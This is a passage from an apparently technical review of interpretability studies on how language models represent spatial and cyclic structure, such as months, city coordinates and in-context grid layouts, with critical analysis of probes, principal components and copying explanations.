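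where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. The co-occurrence of the words then depends only on the interval between their seasons, so translation symmetry follows from the model and is no longer an assumption. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months changes M by a fixed amount, which matters less and less as the number of seasonal words increases.

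A smaller experiment supports this. With the co-occurrences of the months still deleted, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle of months, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not put the months in order.

Karkada and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to geography, where many words besides place names are associated with particular regions, but they ran the deletion experiment only on months. The experiment shows that the circle survives a change in the statistics a model learns from, which doesn't imply that it survives a change in the prompt given to a trained model.

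### The same map from a different cause

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle of months in another kind of network, an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. With 1,000 numbers to represent 10,000 words, the network arranged the months in a circle in the top two principal components of their representations. This arrangement can let related words help reconstruct each other, since a passage that contains "December", for example, is more likely to contain "Christmas".

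When Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more numbers to encode the same data, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Structure in the components therefore also depends on how tightly a network compresses information. A large model might show a weaker circle or map in its leading components than a small one, even if it contained more information. This is speculative, since an autoencoder is much simpler than a language model.

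In another experiment, a small network learned a map of the US without any help from co-occurrence. It received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to give the direction from one to the other, e.g. that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no pair occurred together more often than another. The network still learned coordinates, because subtracting them is an easy way to do the task. A linear probe recovered the positions of cities left out of the probe's training with an average R² of 0.98.

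To test whether the network used these coordinates, Prieto and colleagues removed all the other dimensions, more than 90% of the total, from the representations of the cities. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed the coordinates and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 22.4%, about what guessing among four directions would give.

A map in a language model could have either origin or both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. For real places this check would often be inconclusive, because nearby towns also tend to appear together in text.

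### Shapes outside the leading components

The leading components can also miss a shape that is present in the activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, use a method that tests for a particular shape wherever it lies. The researcher chooses a shape, such as a circle, and calculates the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that each pair of items would have on it. The method then finds a projection W that makes the distances between the projected activations match, by minimising

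Σ over pairs of (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

Tiblias and colleagues measure the fit on held-out activations and shuffle the labels as a control. In a task about durations, three models scored between 2.2 and 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with the shuffled ones (higher is better).

They applied the method to short passages about three people and the dates on which each did something. Versions of a passage had the same context but ended with different questions. When the question was who came first, the dates formed a circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the prompt. When the question was who was born in a particular season, the dates formed separate clusters.

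This is clear evidence that a prompt can change the form of a representation. But the question came after the date, so it couldn't have changed the activations at the date's tokens. The model appears to copy information about the date to later tokens and rearrange it to suit the question.

Tiblias and colleagues compared several shapes for cities, and a sphere fitted best in all three models, though by a modest margin. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sphere scored 2.285, and the runner-up, based on distances along the Earth's surface, scored 2.118. Future work could test whether a question such as "Which city is furthest north?" changes the sphere into a line of latitudes at the end of the prompt.

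### Above, below, left and right

Tehenan and colleagues looked for spatial axes in words such as "above" and "left". They gave a Llama model sentences such as "The mug is above the table", using 61 nouns for household objects and six relations, and trained linear classifiers to identify the relation from the last token before the period. The classifiers were right every time at all three reported layers. This was an easy test, because each sentence contained the name of its relation.

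Their more interesting claims are about geometry. If the model has spatial axes, the vectors for opposite relations should point in opposite directions, and the vector for a diagonal relation such as "diagonally above and to the left" should be the sum of the vectors for its two parts. They tested both predictions using the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They compared the vectors in the full 3,072-dimensional activation space and after projecting them onto two or three principal components.

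The diagonals match their predicted directions very well after projection, but poorly before it.

| Diagonals tested (layer 24) | Mean cosine, full space | Mean cosine, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Four, in two dimensions | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Twelve, in three dimensions | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The two-dimensional result is unlikely to be due to chance. All four diagonals were within 8.4° of the predicted direction, and a random direction in a plane would be that close less than 5% of the time. But the wording of the sentences is a simpler explanation than a spatial axis. "Diagonally above and to the left" contains the words "above" and "left", so its activation could resemble a mixture of the two even if the model did not represent how they relate in space.

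The gap between 0.40 and 0.99 also shows how much the projection leaves out. If the parts of the diagonal and the sum that lie outside the plane were orthogonal to each other, the plane would contain about 40% of the vectors' squared length, and the projection would leave out the other 60%.

Even inside the plane, the vector for the diagonal and the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left" match only in direction. After projection they are 0.9° apart, but their tips are 7.5 apart. The distance and angle between them in the full space imply that neither is longer than about 16, so one must be much longer than the other. One possible reason is that adding two average activations counts everything the sentences have in common twice. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this difference because it doesn't depend on length.

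### Are the opposites really opposite?

The paper's results for opposites are confusing. The text says that "above" and "below" point in opposite directions, which would give a cosine near −1, but the cosines in the tables are positive.

| Pair (layer 24) | Reported cosine, full space | Reported cosine, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Left and right | 0.96 | 0.997 |
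| In front and behind | 0.11 | 0.995 |

Tehenan and colleagues most likely reversed one vector in each pair of opposites before comparing them. Otherwise, these numbers would mean that opposites point the same way. Their results for a smaller Llama model support this reading. If "above" and "below" pointed one way and "left" and "right" another, the main component would separate the two pairs, and the cosine between "above" and "left" after projection would be roughly −0.8, but they report −0.05.

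With the signs corrected, only "left" and "right" are nearly opposite in the full space, with a cosine of −0.96. "In front" and "behind" are almost perpendicular there, with a cosine of −0.11, although they appear almost exactly opposite in the projection.

Projecting onto principal components can make unrelated vectors look like opposites. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (½, ½), and subtracting it leaves (½, −½) and (−½, ½). The only principal component therefore runs along (1, −1), and the original vectors project onto it at +0.71 and −0.71, which are exact opposites. The same would happen with the vectors for two unrelated words, such as "stapler" and "Tuesday".

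The outcome is less guaranteed with six relations and three dimensions, because six unrelated vectors would not reliably fall into the three correct pairs. The pairing is therefore some evidence of structure, but the size of the cosines after projection is weak evidence of how the model itself arranges the relations.

Tehenan and colleagues also report that three components explain nearly 100% of the variance in the probe directions. For the additional models, the paper describes fitting the components to only four vectors (above, below, left and right). Any four vectors span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so three components would always explain exactly 100% of their variance. The figure is more informative if it refers to all six relations, whose vectors can span five dimensions.

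In either case, the result concerns the variance between a handful of probe vectors, not between activations. The activations also differ by the objects in the sentences, for example, which could easily account for more variance than the relations do. The result therefore doesn't show that spatial relations are among the leading components of the model's activations.

It is also unclear which model the main results describe. The model is given as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the text but as an 8B version in the main figure's caption. It is probably the 3B model, since Llama 3.2 has no 8B version. The layers also differ between the methods section (8, 12 and 24) and the results (8, 16 and 24).

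The geometry would be more convincing with a control that uses non-spatial opposites, such as fitting the projection to "hot", "cold", "cheap" and "expensive" and testing it on "hot and cheap". If the cosines were again around 0.99, the match would reflect the method or the shared words. Varying the wording would also help, because all the single-relation sentences follow the same template. We don't know whether "Under the table is the mug" would give the same direction as "The mug is below the table".

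## How does the spatial code change from layer to layer?

Probing studies report that probe scores for real places, whose locations a model has learned in training, rise through about the first half of the layers and then level off. When the prompt instead describes a scene or a series of moves, scores often peak in the early or middle layers and then fall.

Gurnee and Tegmark found the rise and plateau in three sizes of Llama-2 and six of Pythia. They connect it to research on factual recall, which found that the MLPs of early to middle layers add facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so a location stays readable unless one of them cancels it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a nonlinear probe could still recover places' coordinates from the model's last hidden state.

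### Positions the model has to work out

An and colleagues report the clearest decline. They used three tasks:

- **Relational:** The prompt lists facts such as "B is left of A" and asks where one object is relative to another.
- **Orientation:** The model has to identify the direction it is facing after a series of turns.
- **Position updating:** The model starts at (0, 0, 0), follows instructions to move, reflect, rotate or scale its position, and has to pick the final coordinates.

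Every question has four options, and the model answers with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning. An and colleagues wrote the questions separately in English, Chinese and Arabic, but kept the reasoning steps the same. For each task and language, they trained linear probes on 2,000 questions and tested them on another 200. The table gives the best R² and the layer where it occurred.

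| Model | Language | Relational | Position updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | English | 0.37 (layer 19) | 0.40 (layer 20) |
| | Chinese | 0.24 (19) | 0.46 (20) |
| | Arabic | 0.26 (20) | 0.42 (20) |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | English | 0.38 (25) | 0.39 (26) |
| | Chinese | 0.25 (22) | 0.35 (24) |
| | Arabic | 0.27 (24) | 0.35 (24) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | English | 0.31 (31) | 0.17 (31) |
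| | Chinese | 0.21 (31) | 0.16 (31) |
| | Arabic | 0.17 (31) | 0.16 (31) |

For orientation, the best R² was about 0 for every model and language.

In the tuned models, scores peak roughly 70–85% of the way through the layers. An and colleagues describe a sharp decline after that, but the last three rows don't fit this pattern. Those rows also can't be labelled correctly, because Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. They may belong to the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. If so, layer 31 is the last one (numbering starts at 0), and this model's scores didn't decline at all. The paper's text also gives a lower, earlier peak for position updating, about 0.25 near layer 16.

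### How much could a tally of words explain?

The relational scores may not require the model to combine any relations. Each fact moves one unit along an axis, and the probe has to predict the sum of the moves on the path from the first object to the last. Suppose the activation contains only a tally of all the moves in the prompt, including those that are not on the path. If a prompt has S facts on average and D of them are on the path, the best score from the tally is

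R² = D / S

An and colleagues attach each new object to a random earlier one, and their prompts have 3 to 10 facts. If all permitted attachments are equally likely, S is 6.5 and D is about 2.8, so R² is about 0.42, which is higher than any relational score in the table. A probe could therefore reach this score by counting "left" and "right", even if the model has not computed the objects' positions.

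A tally of turns doesn't help with orientation, since four right turns give the same heading as none. This could explain why the orientation probes scored 0. The models probably weren't tracking heading either, because Qwen chose the right answer only 23–28% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. A tally of moves would help somewhat with position updating, but reflections, rotations and scaling make it hard to estimate how much.

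### Languages, features and interventions

The language of the prompt affected the probes' scores more than it affected which layer scored highest. Relational scores were highest in English for all three models. For position updating, the tuned Qwen model had its highest probe score in Chinese, the language in which its answers were least accurate (52.5%, compared with 57.5% in Arabic and 62% in English). Llama's answers can't be compared this way. At most 4% of them were right, far below chance, so the model probably wasn't answering with a letter.

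An and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders at the layers where the probes did best. They classified 3–5% of the features as spatial, including some that respond to one compass direction or a range of coordinates. Only 12–18% of features overlapped between tasks. The languages shared some frequently active features, but far fewer of the features that contributed most to the answers. An and colleagues conclude that the model reaches similar results in different languages through different internal pathways.

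The low overlap is weak evidence for this. Each task and language appears to have had its own autoencoder, and two autoencoders can divide even the same activations into different features. Training was also very short. It stopped after 300 to 400 steps, although the learning rate was supposed to rise gradually over the first 1,000.

The interventions are more informative. To study position updating, An and colleagues changed one instruction in a prompt, such as "left" to "right", and recorded the resulting activations. They then inserted these activations while the model processed the original prompt. This shifted the model's output towards the answer for the changed prompt, most strongly when they inserted the activations in layers 14 to 18.

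Inserting activations in the final layers had little effect, but the position may still have been encoded there. The final activation at the last token determines the model's answer, so replacing it entirely would have replaced the answer too. The researchers therefore presumably changed only earlier tokens or part of the activation. If they changed earlier tokens, the relevant information had probably already reached the last token.

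In another experiment, removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on position updating and by 29% on orientation, while removing non-spatial features made almost no difference. The orientation result is hard to interpret as a loss of spatial information because, even if the 29% is a relative drop, it would take the tuned Qwen model from 28% to about 20%, which is below chance. Removing the features may have disrupted something else, such as the model's ability to answer with a letter.

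### Grids and relation words

Martorell found much earlier peaks in Llama-3.1-8B. For coordinates and prose, R² was highest around layer 5 of 32, then dipped and partly recovered in the final layers. For drawn grids, it peaked around layer 10 and then declined.

Averaging over tokens may explain this difference. Coordinates and prose state where the agent is, so the average includes the relevant words from the start. In a drawing, moving the agent only changes the order of the symbols. Llama models use order only through attention, so before the first layer the average is nearly the same wherever the agent is. The position can be read from the average only after attention has combined the symbols with their order.

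An early peak may therefore only mean that the wording is easiest to read there. The units that track a feature in all six formats tend to be deeper. Those for border cells are mostly in layers 8 to 18, those for correct moves in layers 12 to 22, and those for the x position in the middle and later layers. Most of the units for the y position, however, are in the earliest layers.

Tehenan and colleagues report that relations such as "above" and "below" become more orderly with depth. Their classifiers were right every time at layers 8, 16 and 24, so they can't show a trend, and the claim depends on the angles between the relation vectors. In the table, a value of 1 means that two vectors are exact opposites, assuming the researchers reversed one vector in each pair.

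| Pair | Full space, layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | After projection, layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Left and right | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| In front and behind | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

The improvement appears mainly after projection onto principal components, which can make even unrelated vectors look like opposites. In the full space, only "left" and "right" become clearly more opposite. The diagonals don't support the claim either. In the full space, the average cosine between a diagonal and the sum of its parts falls from 0.43 at layer 16 to 0.34 at layer 24, and after projection it barely changes (from 0.92 to 0.93). In Qwen3-1.7B, the full-space value for "above" and "below" falls from 0.50 at layer 16 to 0.20 at layer 20.

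### What could reconcile the patterns?

Keeping a stored fact is more useful to a model than keeping a temporary result. Lisbon's location could be relevant to many continuations of a text, whereas the agent's position after the third of eight moves is needed only until the fourth move.

The choice of which token to probe also matters. The studies of real places mostly probe the name, where the model can't yet determine what information later tokens will require. An and colleagues don't specify which token they probed, but their prompts end with "The answer is". If they used the last token, a decline in the late layers is unsurprising, because the final layer's activation there is used only to predict the next token. That token is a letter from A to D, and the options are in random order, so the letter carries no information about spatial position.

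If this is right, location should stay readable when the next token depends on it directly. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* provides some evidence for this. The researchers gave fine-tuned models a description of a place and the start of an answer, so that the coordinates came next. They probed the token at that point, and in most settings the probes' error was lowest near the final layer. The comparison is loose because they used nonlinear probes and different models.

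A small model trained only on grids shows how late layers can shift towards predicting the next word. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on random walks such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", giving the grid's 16 points new names in every walk. The R² for a point's coordinates rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8.

One experiment tested when the model stopped relying on the tokens for the earlier directions by setting their activations to zero, one layer at a time. The task was to complete a loop of 4 to 12 steps. Zeroing the activations in early layers reduced accuracy to near zero, but accuracy was 100% from layer 8 onwards because the model had by then stored the information required for the task elsewhere.

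In layers 11 and 12, the leading principal components grouped points by the moves available from them instead of by position. The four central points, which allow a move in any direction, formed a single cluster. This grouping is useful for prediction because the token after a point's name is always a direction. The coordinates could still be readable in these layers, since they don't have to be among the leading components.

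Within one model, some information about a grid can also remain easy to decode through the last layer while other information about the same grid becomes harder to decode. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) probes a transformer trained on a puzzle with 81 cells arranged in rows, columns and boxes. Probes for the state of the rows, columns and boxes were nearly perfect from layer 4 to the last layer. Probes for which digits could go in a cell did equally well in the middle layers, but much worse at the last layer.

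None of these studies varies one factor at a time. One could give a model the same position-updating questions, ask for a letter in one condition and coordinates in the other, and probe the last token in both. If the decline in late layers occurred only with letters, the form of the answer would be the cause.

### Does a steady score mean a steady code?

Most of these studies train a new probe at each layer. A plateau therefore shows that location stays readable, but not that the model keeps encoding it in the same direction. For example, if the residual stream represents latitude as (y, 0) and a later layer adds (−y, y), the representation becomes (0, y), and a probe trained before that layer no longer works.

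*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how far a probe transfers between two contexts, and the same geometry applies to two layers. Let u₁ be the average activation for northern cities minus the average for southern cities at one layer, and u₂ the same difference at another. A probe of length 1 along u₁ separates the two groups at the second layer by

α ‖u₂‖

where α is the cosine of the angle between u₁ and u₂. If α is 1, the probe separates them as well as a probe along u₂ would. If α is 0, it doesn't separate them at all, and if α is negative, it puts the northern cities in the south.

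*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that a probe from a single layer may capture only part of a direction that changes with depth. Its method tracks the direction through the layers and selects the probe's layer based on where the direction stabilizes.

No study seems to have tested whether a spatial probe transfers between layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested this for probes of a model's preferences. After about layer 26, a probe from any layer worked well on the others, but transfer between early and late layers was poor. The probe directions formed two groups, layers 2–17 and 29–59, nearly perpendicular to each other. The paper measures transfer with an ordinary correlation, which ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, so neither can explain the poor transfer.

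The model might likewise encode location along one direction while it assembles a name and along another in the layers where probe accuracy plateaus. Applying the latitude probe from each layer to all the others in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, and reporting the rank correlation as well as R², would test this directly.

A code that changes between layers can still persist across prompts if it is the same for every prompt at each layer. But comparing prompts at a single layer can be misleading, because the wording may affect the layer at which a position becomes readable. In Martorell's experiments, for example, readability had peaked by layer 5 for coordinate formats but peaked several layers later for drawn grids.

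## Can a prompt impose a new spatial layout on familiar words?

Models learn in training that apples are fruit and that Tuesday follows Monday. Park and colleagues used their random walks to test whether a prompt can give such words a new arrangement. In the main experiment, the walk moved between 16 unrelated words placed at random on a 4×4 grid.

At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and computed the principal components of the 16 averages. With a long enough walk, the averages formed a slightly distorted grid when plotted on the top two components at layer 26. They found similar results with rings and hexagonal lattices, and in four other Llama and Gemma models. Ransome replicated the main result in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026).

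For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring. At layer 6 their activations were close together, as their meanings would suggest, but around layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other. The separation also grew with more context.

Park and colleagues conclude that the new layout overrides what the model learned about the words. The plots support a narrower claim, because they show only two of the up to 15 components that 16 averages can have. The other components could still encode that apples and mangos are both fruit. Refitting a probe for the words' ordinary meanings would test this.

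### Days of the week in the wrong order

In the scrambled-week experiment, the prompt listed pairs of neighbouring days from a new ring that contradicted the usual order of the week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth principal components, while the first two still showed the usual weekly circle.

A prompt can add a new layout without removing the old one. The learned structure persisted among the leading components, even though the prompt paired days that don't follow each other. The model's predictions changed more than these components did. At first the predictions followed the normal week, but that tendency dropped quickly and then faded slowly as predictions that fit the new ring took over.

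The prompt is the more likely cause of the new ring in the third and fourth components, although a ring could also arise there without any prompt. Points on a circle often produce a finer wave in the next two components, like the shorter waves in Karkada and colleagues' theory. For the days of the week, that wave gives the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. But this is only one of 360 possible rings, and the new ring became clearer in these components as the model saw more pairs.

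### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

To measure how well activations match a layout, Park and colleagues use Dirichlet energy. Let hᵢ be the average activation for word i, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the layout and 0 otherwise. Then

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The energy is low if neighbours have similar activations. For a path of three words, A–B–C, with one number per word, the sum counts each edge in both directions.

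| Values at A, B, C | Squared difference, A–B | Squared difference, B–C | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 × (4 + 1) = 10 |

Low energy alone doesn't prove that a model has found the layout. The energy would be 0 if all three words had the value 5, and halving every activation would divide it by four. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. The ratio is 4/12 = 0.33 for the first row and 10/12 = 0.83 for the second. Its average over all possible orders of the three values is 0.67.

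Park and colleagues checked a standardised version of the energy too. The results were similar but noisier, especially for rings.

### Why low energy makes the layout visible

Any set of activations can be split into perpendicular patterns across the words. If σₖ is the size of pattern k, and uₖ is the pattern scaled to length 1, then

E = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ)

On the three-word path, one pattern rises steadily (−1, 0, 1) and another zigzags (1, −2, 1). Scaled to length 1, the steady pattern has an energy of 2 and the zigzag has an energy of 6. A constant pattern has zero energy, but principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean.

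Suppose the activations must have a variance of 3 along one pattern and 1 along the other. Giving the larger variance to the steady pattern gives a total of 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12, while the reverse gives 3 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 20. The arrangement with the smaller total makes the steady pattern the first principal component, which puts the words in the order of the path.

Park and colleagues prove more generally that if activations have the lowest possible energy for a required amount of spread, their leading components are the smoothest patterns on the graph. For a grid, using the two smoothest patterns as coordinates usually produces a good drawing of it. Llama's actual components matched the predicted patterns with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

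The theorem assumes that the energy is at its minimum, so falling energy does not guarantee that the layout appears in the top components. With the scrambled week, the energy fell in the third and fourth components while the old circle remained in the first two.

### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to valid neighbours of the current word. As the context grew, accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast phase. The fast phase started later on larger graphs.

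They infer that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions, and suggest that it runs an internal process that minimises the energy. But the layout appearing first doesn't show that it causes the predictions to improve. Both could result from another process that affects the activations sooner than the predictions.

An obvious candidate is copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, a model can predict "bird" the next time it sees "apple", and this is always a valid step. Park and colleagues considered a simple version in which the model is right whenever it has seen the current word before. With n words drawn at random, the chance of this after l tokens is

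p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 50 words, p is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. Neither this curve nor a version that requires two earlier appearances matched the model's slow and fast phases. The mismatch rules out a perfect copier with a fixed threshold, but a real copying mechanism could be unreliable at first and become more accurate as examples accumulate.

### Could copying produce the grid?

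*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Andy Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that copying explains both the accuracy and the grid. An induction circuit combines two types of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to the current one. When a word appears again, induction heads use this information to find what followed it earlier.

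Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each behaviour on repeated random text. Switching off the strongest heads had the following effects on the 4×4 grid task.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the top two components |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
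| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

The fourth row shows that the grid can remain visible when the model has lost much of its ability to continue the walk. The last row suggests that the grid comes from the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Averaging over many appearances of a word gives its own activation plus a blend of all its neighbours' activations.

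The three-word path shows why this creates a layout. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that all three words are equally far apart. Adding to each word the average of its neighbours gives

A′ = a + b, B′ = b + (a + c)/2, C′ = c + b

B′ is now exactly halfway between A′ and C′. The words lie on a straight line in the order of the path, although the original vectors contained no information about that order. The normalised energy falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear 4×4 grid.

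Individual activations in Llama fit this account. The activation at "math" tends to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word is "plane" or "egg". Much of the grid in the plots may therefore come from averaging, which doesn't require any single activation to contain a map.

The explanation has gaps, several of which the ICLR Blogposts article acknowledges. Real attention heads transform the information they copy, but the simulation adds it unchanged. Also, previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear.

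### Repeated mixing across layers

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible explanation for the delay. Two of them also worked on the original study. They assume that attention at each layer combines four patterns: attention to earlier copies of the same word, to its neighbours in the layout, to all words, and to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, these patterns covered more than 70% of the attention connections.

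Under this assumption, the activations for each word converge on a single vector as the context grows, with an error proportional to 1/√k at position k. The model also repeatedly averages each word with its neighbours across layers, which removes sharp differences between neighbours faster than gradual ones.

Suppose 16 words lie on a ring and each layer replaces each word's vector with half of itself plus half of the average of its two neighbours' vectors. The table shows how much of a wave around the ring remains.

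| Cycles around the ring | Left after one layer | Left after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 68% |
| 2 | 85% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

The one-cycle waves soon dominate and place the words in a circle. Ordinary meanings fade because they vary more or less at random from one neighbour to the next. The energy falls as the short waves disappear, but the long ones remain, so it doesn't reach zero. Yang and colleagues therefore see the falling energy as a side effect of averaging rather than something the model optimizes.

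The main version of the theory treats the attention patterns as given and leaves out the residual connections, which would help preserve the words' original meanings. It also describes the limit of infinitely many layers. This may be why it doesn't match the result for the scrambled week, where the theory predicts that the weekly circle should fade, but the circle stayed in the top two components.

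The theory predicts that models will tolerate occasional errors in the walk. Yang and colleagues replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to random words, and the model stopped predicting invalid moves once it had enough context. Copying could produce the same result, since a jump that occurs once is outnumbered by dozens of valid steps from the same word.

### Is the layout more than a by-product?

Park and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on the leading components. They changed the last word's activation so that its values on these components matched another word's average, then checked whether the top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

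| Layout | No change | Two components changed | Three components changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20% | 61% | 77% |
| Grid | 17% | 57% | 68% |
| Hexagonal lattice | 7% | 30% | 42% |

Changing random directions instead had almost no effect, so the components influence the output. But this doesn't show that the model uses a map, because the change also makes the activation more like the other word's, and a copying circuit might then retrieve what followed that word.

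Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying and structure both contribute. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a walk on a grid and another on a ring, both ending at the same word, and inserted the final activation from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. This moved the model's preference 60% of the way towards grid neighbours at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30. Inserting the activation in late layers also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring prompt.

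They treat that last result as evidence against pure copying, but the inserted activation came from a 1,400-token walk on a grid with only 24 edges. The walk must have crossed most edges dozens of times, so by layer 30 the activation could already contain predictions copied from earlier in the prompt.

Their finding that mixed prompts produce both layouts in perpendicular sets of components is also less decisive than it seems, because principal components are always perpendicular to each other. Applying Arditi's simulated mixing to the same prompts would show whether it also separates the layouts.

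Their energy measure also does not show the layout becoming clearer. Lower values mean a better fit, but on a 16-word ring the energy rose from 0.785 after a short context to 0.828 (±0.076) after 1,400 tokens. Both values are below the roughly 1.07 expected for unrelated vectors, so they are consistent with some ring structure in the activations.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that exact copying isn't the whole explanation. The study used a 4×4 grid in which each position stood for four words with similar meanings. Each step in the prompt gave Gemma-2-27B one of a position's four words, chosen at random. The researchers left out certain transitions between individual words in neighbouring positions. After long contexts, the model still scored these unseen neighbours above words from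 non-neighbouring positions, though less clearly than neighbours that had appeared together.

A model that only repeats observed pairs can't do this, but one that also generalises to similar words might. If "snow" often came before "dog", it could predict "dog" after "rain" too. Using four unrelated words for each position would remove this shortcut.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence. On a 6×6 grid, the model did almost equally well whether or not the exact five-word test sequence had appeared earlier, which they take as a sign that it doesn't rely only on copying. But in a walk of about 1,000 words, each of the 120 possible steps from one word to the next occurs about eight times, so one more appearance should make little difference even to a model that only copies earlier steps.

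### Can the model use the layout for another task?

Lepori and colleagues designed a task that requires more than continuing the walk. The prompt gives a walk over a grid or line, followed by examples of a rule that maps each word to another, such as the word two steps below it. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 with 1,000 random placements of the words per condition, usually with ten examples.

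All four models performed poorly. Their best accuracy on grids was about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid. For the one-step rule, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time.

Guessing by elimination could also be right 33% of the time on the two-step rule, which makes the 40% less impressive than it looks given that the walk never contains a two-step move. Only eight words on a 4×4 grid have another word two steps below them, and the prompt shows six of these pairs. If the six are all different, only three words other than the query haven't appeared in the examples, and one of them is the answer.

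Lepori and colleagues gave the models explicit coordinates for every word to check whether the rule itself was too hard. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. The comparison isn't perfect, because the coordinates also specify which way is down, whereas a model given a walk has to work that out from the examples.

The normalised energy of the activations was higher for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk, so the layout had become less clear by the time the model had to use it. The copying explanation predicts this, because in the examples the preceding token is no longer a neighbour from the walk. If that explanation is right, the layout depends partly on the local order of the text and doesn't stay attached to the words.

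Longer walks didn't help. Neither did showing a model several completed versions of the task before the real one.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash), which write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored near 100% when the prompt stated the layout, so the difficulty lay in inferring the grid from the walk or using it afterwards. Results improved but were still imperfect when the prompt gave the grid's size and stated that the examples mapped one position to another.

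### The kind of task and the course of a conversation

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how the shape of a sequence of activations depends on the task. If vₖ is the change in the activation from token k to token k + 1, the bend at token k + 1 is the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁. An angle of 0 means the activations continue in a straight line.

On the 6×6 grid, longer contexts made the path straighter in Gemma's middle layers, by about 0.75 standard deviations. The straightening tracked the scores of valid neighbours. Ordinary prose also produced straighter paths than shuffled words.

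Question-and-answer examples did not show this pattern consistently. When the model had to name the capitals of countries, only the path through the repeated formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the answers did not change, and for riddles it became less straight. So although straightening accompanies learning in a grid walk, it is not a general sign that a model has learned from its prompt.

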